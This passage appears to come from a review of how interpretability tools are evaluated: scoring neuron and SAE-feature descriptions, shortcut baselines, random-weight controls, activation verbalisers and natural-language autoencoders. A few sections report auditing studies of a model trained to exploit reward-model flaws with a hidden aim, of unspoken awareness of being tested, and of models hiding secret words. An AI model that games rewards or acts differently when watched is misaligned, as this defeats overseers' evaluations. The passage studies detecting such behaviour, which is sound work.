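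The score for simulation is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p over all the tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the correlation, so the simulator's predictions don't have to be on the same scale as the activations.

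Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) added two yes-or-no tests and applied them to SAE features. In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the language model judges whether they fit the description. Passages on which the feature is active count as positives, and the rest count as negatives.

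The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives judged "yes" + share of negatives judged "no")

A typical fuzzing run on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has 20 positives and 5 negatives. A scorer that always answers "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Early warnings

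Researchers knew before these methods existed that highly activating passages can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model from 2018. They found that the sentences in a dataset that most activated a given neuron often shared an obvious pattern, but that the pattern changed when they searched a different dataset. Anyone who used only one dataset would have reached a simple and convincing description that was wrong in general. The team attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of English.

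Scoring the description on text from another source would reveal this problem, but scoring it on the original dataset would not, because the description predicts the neuron's behaviour there.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description and on no other text. They also intervened to see whether the neurons had the causal role that the descriptions implied. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons they described showed little or no sign of that causal role.

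One reason is that simulation, detection and fuzzing test only when a neuron is active, which depends on its incoming weights. They don't test what it adds to the residual stream, which depends on its outgoing weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John", so it could get a high score and still leave out the neuron's contribution to the answer.

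### Scores without the description

A more basic check is whether high scores require the description at all. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried to get high scores with simple rules that use neither the description nor the words of the passage. The rules use only facts about how the software built the test, such as how many tokens are marked. They are extreme guess-only baselines because they don't even include a guess about what the feature means.

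The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 small. The scorers were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Neuronpedia had kept their answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring software.

In a positive, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in the passage. A negative has no such tokens, so the software marks tokens at random positions. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per positive, including weakly active ones, rounded up.

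Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one word in a positive passage, 2 on the next word and 0 on all the others. The threshold is 3, so only the first word gets a mark. But two words are active, so if the other positives are similar, each negative will get two marks. Someone could then identify the negatives by their two marks, without knowing what the feature responds to.

In a stored run for GPT-2 feature 24047, every positive passage has one mark and every negative passage has two, so counting marks gives the right answer for all 25 passages. Across the GPT-2 runs, positive passages have 1.9 marks on average and negative passages have 3.6.

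The counting rule answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to negatives. The software calculates that number from the positives' true activations, so an ordinary guesser would not have it. Chen also tried two rules that don't need the number. One answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the largest number in any passage of the run. The other uses only one passage at a time and answers "yes" if all the marked tokens are next to one another.

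| Method | Information used | GPT-2 runs | Gemma runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scorers | description, text and marks | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| Counting rule | marks, plus the number given to negatives | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's largest number | all marks in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one unbroken stretch | marks in one passage | 0.924 | 0.730 |

Chen found the last two rules by looking at the data, which tends to exaggerate how well a rule works. Chen therefore tested both rules, unchanged, on 500 new GPT-2 features. They scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The Gemma results are less certain because they come from only 27 runs on 12 features, and the advantage of the rule based on the largest number could be anywhere from −0.134 to 0.171.

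Simulation scores have a similar weakness. Neuronpedia's stored passages for the GPT-2 features are 17 tokens long, and the software usually centres them on the token with the highest activation, so the ninth token has the peak in 91.3% of the active passages. A "simulator" that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gets an average correlation of 0.732. Jev, a commercial model that Chen used as a scorer, got 0.478 on 49 of these features when it had the real descriptions.

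OpenAI's original data contain a different cue, because the files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used the shortcut. But the result shows that recognising which passages are active can produce a correlation this high without any information about which words in them matter.

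### What the cues do to real scores

Scorers may not use a shortcut that is available to them. In the fuzzing runs, neither language model was less likely to accept positives that happened to have the same number of marks as the negatives. Gemini may have used the position of the marks, since it accepted positives with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other positives from the same run. Llama's difference was under 4 points and could have been due to chance.

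Chen then rebuilt the tests so that positives and negatives had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, about chance. Llama's score changed by only 0.001 from the 0.861 it got when Chen reran it on the original tests, so its score had evidently depended on the text.

This makes the counting result less damaging than the headline figures suggest. The rule shows that a score of 0.84 is possible on these data without a description, so the score alone can't establish that a description is good. But the rule doesn't show that Llama's judgements were worthless. A researcher has to give the scorer false descriptions to find out whether they score well.

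Chen did this by shuffling the descriptions, so that each feature was scored with another feature's description. For this test, Chen used 64-token passages cut at random points, which removes the position cue. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, and the real description scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the Llama in the fuzzing runs, averaged 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Both models therefore depend on the description when the position cue is removed.

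Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it passes two conditions:

score with the real description > best score of any rule that ignores descriptions

score with a shuffled description ≤ best score of any rule that ignores descriptions

The second condition is fairly easy to meet, because a description taken from another feature will usually be about something unrelated. Researchers more often make smaller mistakes. For example, they might describe a feature that responds to Colorado as "US states", which would predict many of the right passages. Deliberately scoring such near misses would give a better estimate of how often a plausible but false description passes.

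A scorer can also learn to predict activations without descriptions. Chen trained a small language model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's stored passages. It scored 0.526 when training included the descriptions and 83% of that, 0.438, when every description was blank. On the passages cut at random points, the version trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

### Whether the rankings are wrong

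Researchers often use these scores to compare SAEs or methods of writing descriptions. If a shortcut raises every score by the same amount, the comparisons could still be right. Chen made this point in defence of published work and found no proof that any published ranking is wrong.

Chen compared Jev's ranking of 49 features on the stored passages with its ranking on the new ones. The rank correlation (the Pearson correlation between positions in the two rankings) was 0.732. The correlation between the stored scores and those of the middle-token rule was lower, at 0.512. This suggests that the ranking depends more on how well the descriptions fit than on where the software cut the passages. Jev's scores were higher on the stored passages, but in a further experiment the difference came from the passages' shorter length, not from the centring.

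The test may have been too weak to find a problem. When Chen planted a position cue in half of the features, the test did not detect any harm to the ranking in 200 attempts. Chen also checked a published comparison of two SAE sizes for Gemma 2 9B, in which the larger SAE scored 0.03 higher at fuzzing. Removing the cue from the marks changed the difference by only 0.004. The cue therefore had little effect on this comparison, but Chen checked only one pair of SAEs with one scorer.

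Chen, van der Ben and colleagues (2026) found that settings in the scoring software affect scores more than the design of the SAE does, and that fuzzing is the least stable of the measures they tested. A small advantage for one SAE may therefore disappear when another team uses different settings.

### Untrained networks and random directions

A description can also be accurate without being about anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, feature descriptions scored similarly for the random and trained models, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations of both about equally well.

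Even an untrained transformer turns each token into its own vector, which remains part of the residual stream. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active whenever a particular word appears. If that word is "the", the description "the word 'the'" would be accurate and would score well. The high score does not show that the model has learned a concept or uses it in a computation.

Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the features are. A feature that responds to many expressions of anger is harder to explain by the input words alone than one that responds to the word "angry". Researchers have found similar problems when applying probes and causal analyses to untrained networks.

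Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but prevented parts of the SAE from learning. They used three versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to activate each feature.
- In the soft-frozen version, the directions can change a little but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
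- In the frozen-encoder version, the patterns that activate each feature are random, while the thresholds and the directions can change.

The team compared these with ordinary SAEs on four standard measures. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and further tests used another of its layers and Llama-3-8B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The interpretability score comes from automatic descriptions like those above. Sparse probing tests how well individual features correspond to known concepts such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without affecting others.

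| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The ordinary SAE's largest advantage is 0.06, and it has none in causal editing, the measure that comes closest to testing what the features do. Its advantage should have been much larger if these measures mainly rewarded discovering the model's own features. The 0.03 difference in interpretability comes from a single training run, so it might not replicate.

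Some of the partly random SAEs' success may reflect real learning, however. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was originally perpendicular to it. The frozen-decoder version still learns when its features should be active, which is what the automatic descriptions test. Even so, a researcher who has only the four scores can't tell whether an SAE found its directions in the model or was given most of them at random.

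To test directly whether SAEs find the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding together about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each and checked how many of the true directions had a close match among the SAE's features.

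When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers believe they are in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered very different shares of the true directions. The TopK design recovered 43%, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common ones.

The result depended heavily on the data. When every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, one of the other designs, recovered three out of 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. So SAEs can succeed at this task, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have. The experiment also assumes that real activations are sums of separate directions, the same hypothesis SAEs depend on.

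Some measures do distinguish trained components from random ones. Explained variance fell by 0.06 when the SAE was partly random, and the steering test that Tan and colleagues used for agents counts only effects beyond those of a random direction. Shuffled descriptions also score close to zero in Chen's test. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running their partly random SAEs alongside any new design to show how much of the design's score comes from learning. Separately, SAE features can change when researchers retrain the SAE with a different seed.

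### The dispute over legible neurons

The weaknesses of SAEs have revived interest in studying neurons directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to abandon neurons, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire. He had helped discover the polysemantic neurons that made people pessimistic, and had started the OpenAI project that introduced automatic descriptions. About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by that project's most generous measure.

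The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, gives a much higher figure for a modern language model, Qwen3-32B. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each set a pole. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that these numbers depend on how many weak activations the auditor considers and on what counts as one job.

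Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role spreads step by step to related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now has a similar explanation for the cat-and-car neuron and thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

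These explanations are easy to invent afterwards, since a determined reader can find a link between almost any two topics. Cammarata's best protection against this is to watch neurons during training. If "diy" appears before "do it yourself", as the explanation predicts, there is evidence for the link beyond the finished neuron. The 90% figure also needs a control, such as having an auditor unknowingly examine sets of passages that come from two different neurons. If the auditor often found one main job in these sets too, the figure would mean little.

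In November, Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

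Testing a description on random text is lenient. For a neuron that responds only to Colorado, the description "US states" would score nearly as well as "Colorado", because most random passages don't mention any state. Passages about other states would better distinguish the two descriptions.

A second result is harder to obtain with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, which worsened the language model's predictions, and then replaced them with activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A description that predicted activity in the wrong places would have repaired less or added new errors. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection, so they had learned something about what drives the neurons.

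Shone and Dunlap, working in a research programme at Anthropic, support part of Goodfire's case by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. In the examples they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Their "John" neuron seems polysemantic judging by the topics that activate it, but it makes the same contribution each time. This supports the argument that neurons are legible, but it also shows that descriptions of neurons need to cover more than the texts that activate them.

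The dispute is partly about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress extra features into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, neurons could be interpretable even though the residual stream still needs something like an SAE to interpret it. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs trained on the residual stream, so the SAEs' poor results don't show whether Cammarata is right about neurons.

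Other critics doubt that legible neurons would make a whole model understandable. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. His reason, as reported by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026), is that approximating what each neuron does is different from understanding how the network works. Cammarata accepts that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

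The number of neurons involved makes Nanda's point more concrete. Tigges and colleagues had reported that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token increased the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. The research group inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). Within families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. In Granite, another family, the number rose only from 121,000 to 170,000.

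inneratom-ai also suspect that the router makes expert neurons look cleaner than they are. If a router sends an expert only tokens of a similar kind, its neurons will appear to specialise in them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

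These counts describe what a model needs to predict ordinary text well, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at the non-profit Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

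## Language models that describe another model's activations

Even with an accurate description of every neuron, a researcher would still have to work out what thousands of active neurons represent together. A verbaliser is a language model that avoids this step by taking whole activation vectors from another model, the target, and describing them or answering questions about them. But the verbaliser's own training also contains a lot of information about the world, so a correct answer may come from that training and not from the target's activations.

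### Types of verbaliser

Suppose a target model processes the text "Paella is a characteristic", and a researcher wants to know whether the model has represented the dish's country of origin. The researcher saves the target's activations from one layer and inserts them into the verbaliser in place of the "x" in the prompt "The country of origin for x". The verbaliser then continues the text, ideally with "Spain".

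Patchscopes, a method from 2024, takes a single activation from the target model, usually at the last token, and inserts it into the verbaliser, the model that describes it. This needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token, and it trains the verbaliser beforehand on activations paired with questions and answers.

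Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million more varied examples. Some ask about instructions given to the target, some ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask for the words just before or after the activations. An activation oracle adds the target's activation v to its own activation h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

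Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to that length, so the oracle can accept vectors of very different sizes.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) does not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the reconstructor R turns z back into a vector. Training reduces the average of

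‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The finished NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language announcement of the method, the company describes an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalisers reveal anything a researcher couldn't get without them. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Asking which country paella comes from is a poor test, because anyone who can read the word "paella" can answer.

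The team used six kinds of question from earlier evaluations of verbalisers, including which country a food comes from, which currency a country uses and which sport an athlete plays. For a guess-only baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

| Share of correct answers | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
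|---|---|---|---|
| Food's country, Llama | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| All six questions, Llama | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Food's country, Ministral | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| All six questions, Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The food question has only 36 examples, so its scores are less reliable than the averages. With Llama, LIT did beat the text-only model on both questions about athletes, scoring 0.84 against 0.76 on the athlete's sport, for example. This could reflect privileged information, but LIT's training also teaches it to answer briefly, which helps when only 20 tokens count.

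Patchscopes scored poorly even though the scoring was generous. The team inserted each activation into every layer of the verbaliser in turn, which gave 32 answers with Llama, and gave credit if any was right. When they later reran the same experiments in a different order on their hardware, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. A slight change to the food question lowered accuracy by as much as 60%. In another example, the target's input was about a New Zealand coin, but the question falsely stated that the currency must be the shekel. The LIT verbaliser answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

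These benchmarks would penalise a verbaliser for reporting a target model's mistake. If the target wrongly represented paella as Portuguese, a researcher would want the verbaliser to answer "Portugal", but the benchmark would mark that answer wrong.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar weakness in experiments on whether models can report their own internal states. In one experiment, Llama-3-70B had to predict whether its activations had favoured a fact it remembered or a contradictory claim in the prompt. It chose correctly among three categories 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time.

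### Rebuilding the text from the activations

A verbaliser doesn't receive the original text, but it could still use the text-only strategy if the activations contain enough information to recover that text. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild each passage from the target's activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary language model.

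Texts rebuilt from the activations of every token scored about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Given these texts, the language model answered the food question correctly 59% of the time, about the same as with the original text and better than LIT's 45%.

The best BLEU score from a single activation was only 13. The rebuilt text often kept the structure but changed the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The rebuilt text still gave the right country for 22–33% of foods, depending on the models used, compared with 21% for Patchscopes. Patchscopes did much better at identifying an athlete's sport (73% compared with 31–49%), although it had 32 attempts at each answer.

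The experiment shows that verbalisers could answer many of these questions by rebuilding the text, though not that they actually do so. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the target had computed the answer itself.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

The answer to the food question could come from either the target or the verbaliser, because both models contain information about paella. For their third experiment, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and asked about each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the target, but not the verbaliser, on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. They then gave the target only "My name is" followed by a name, and had the verbaliser complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x".

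The data had three versions. In the first, the attributes suited the names. In the second, the team shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, all the names and attributes were made up.

| Version | Example | Question | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Mohammad Aziz: Pakistan, biryani | Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| | | Favourite food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
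| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz: France, asado | Country | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| | | Favourite food | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Made up | Thexyx Wyryx: Lumina, Braiseroast | Country | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | | Favourite food | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's 0.72 in the first version is misleading, even though it is twice the text-only score. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, LIT output the country the target had learned only 3% of the time and the country that suited the name 94% of the time. If the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was from France, LIT would probably still have output "Pakistan".

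Patchscopes seemed to recover some shuffled facts, scoring 24% on favourite sport and 27% on favourite board game. As a check, the team asked a text-only model each question 32 times and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. That model scored 19% on both, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success probably came from having many guesses at questions with few likely answers.

The shuffled result could also have come from the target's own activations. Both models started from Llama 3.1, so those activations may have carried the usual association between the name and Pakistan. They may also have lacked the facts the target had learned. In the made-up version, the target could usually state a person's country when prompted, but it may not have retrieved the country while processing "My name is". In a larger made-up dataset, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations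 identified the country for only 18% of new people, with at most ten possible countries.

A reversed experiment avoids this uncertainty. The team trained the verbaliser on the made-up facts and used an ordinary Llama as the target. The target had no information about these people, so a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. Instead, LIT's answers matched the made-up facts 45% of the time for favourite food and 12% of the time for country. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but those options must have come from the verbaliser.

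LIT averaged 0.27 over all six attributes in this reversed experiment, and 0.24 when both models had learned the made-up facts. The comparison is rough because the second test used people the verbaliser had not read about, but the results show no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the team does not rule out that verbalisers can convey privileged information. They suggest testing verbalisers on questions that the two models answer differently on their own. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. Using two unrelated models would make such disagreements easier to find, but LIT almost always failed when Ministral was given Llama's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a later attempt to train one verbaliser on activations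 from several models.

### Evidence that verbalisers recover more than the text

Verbalisers with more varied training have had some success on harder tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalisers, called oracles, only on ordinary models and then applied them to models that had learned a secret during further training. The oracles had never learned the secret, so they could not recall it.

In one test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a different secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The second test is weaker evidence of privileged information, because anyone who could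 decode the prompt could read the instructions.

Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 invented people. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbaliser to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. Part of the gain could come from better guessing, since training also teaches a verbaliser to give short, relevant answers. Testing the oracle on activations recorded before the target model learned the facts would show how often the oracle guesses correctly.

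Oracles also often give confident wrong answers, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they might be reconstructing the text.

In the NLA study, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the NLA's explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the model replied in Russian, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations named the language that the model later used and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Someone who had only the English prompt would have had little reason to choose the right language.

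The team then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. The NLA had not described this cause, but its output had led the team to look for it.

Another result from the same study is harder to interpret. The team gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Agents with an NLA could discover this hidden aim without access to the training data. Some explanations named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws.

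However, this NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained information about the study. It could have produced the name from those weights, as Li and colleagues' verbaliser did with the made-up facts. This may not matter to an auditor, since the information in a copy's weights reveals what the original learned. But the result therefore does not show that the activations contained the information. An NLA that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would provide a better test.

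### Identifying a state and explaining what it does

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that an NLA's training score cannot show that its explanations are true, even when the reconstruction is excellent. They divide an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that describes what it does. Their example explanation describes a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and "is the model deciding to soften bad news". Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class could leave the score unchanged.

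The formula for the training score supports this argument. An explanation affects the score only through the vector R(z), and the formula doesn't include the model's later behaviour. Two explanations that lead to the same vector get the same score, even if one is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require explanations to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

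Šekrst and Geld also tested which claims the reconstructor uses. Deleting a true claim about the input text increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related subject increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. They conclude that claims help reconstruction by being close to the text's subject, and that true claims usually happen to be closest. The test covered only claims about the text, so it provides no direct evidence about claims that describe the model's reasoning.

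*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) supports their concern with an experiment. In an artificial setting where the correct descriptions were known, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together developed "private codes", false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little evidence of hidden codes, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But paraphrasing a false claim leaves it false, so their test could miss a code made of ordinary but untrue statements.

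Better reconstruction doesn't seem to make explanations more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. That usefulness should be compared with a text-only baseline, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full input would score highly on all their tests of informativeness. In other experiments, these tools did not help predict a model's behaviour.

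The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that some explanations have passed tests that don't depend on reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the NLA's explanation to refer to a mouse. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model switched to a rhyme based on the edit about half the time.

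This shows that the explanation identified something that affects the output, but adding a "mouse" vector might make the word "mouse" more likely in almost any context. A second, more informative experiment used a prompt that asked for an odd number but said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. Because the edit did not simply insert the answer, the result supports the claim that the state carried information about the reward. The effect may be fragile, since the team could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

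Šekrst and Geld accept these results but credit them to the intervention, not to the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the reward experiment reveals a belief, because the edited vector might act more like a new instruction. They propose using interventions to check individual claims as well. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support that claim. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

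Checking whether a model recognises, without saying so, that it is being tested is harder, because nobody can observe the correct answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic.

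Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would change in the same ways. One of the NLA study's controls partly addresses this. The NLA's descriptions rarely mentioned test awareness in real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or manipulative, even though such conversations can resemble safety tests. To separate the two explanations further, researchers could give the model realistic prompts explicitly labeled as tests and strange-looking prompts from real users. The state should be stronger for the realistic prompts if it represents being tested, and stronger for the strange ones if it represents artificiality.

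## Predicting a model's behaviour with and without access to its internals

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps predict what the model will do when the input changes. This test is called counterfactual prediction. Its guess-only baseline is a predictor that reads the same text but gets no evidence from inside the model. If the baseline does as well as a predictor with that evidence, the evidence did not improve the predictions, however convincing it looked.

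Early versions of the test mostly used people as predictors, which made it slow and expensive. *ALMANACS* (2023) introduced an automated benchmark that checked whether explanations helped predict the model's behaviour in situations outside the examples they came from. Later studies often planted a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and asked the predictor whether removing it would change the model's answer. Such hints are easy to study, but they cover only one kind of influence on a model's answer.

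### How CHIVE finds behaviours and their causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. All four authors had helped to develop activation oracles, one of the tools in the test, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. Their system is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) and works in four steps:

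1. The target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts. About 91% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and most of the others involve using software tools.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for something unexpected that happens in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
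3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to find the cause. The target model responds 30 times to each edited prompt, and another language model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the team discards the weaker investigations.

In one investigation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first argument, rounds the result down and adds the second argument, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 responses, even though it often worked through the steps correctly.

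The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading Gemma, because they suggest the limits of a range. The agent's edits also tested other explanations.

| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both arguments "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
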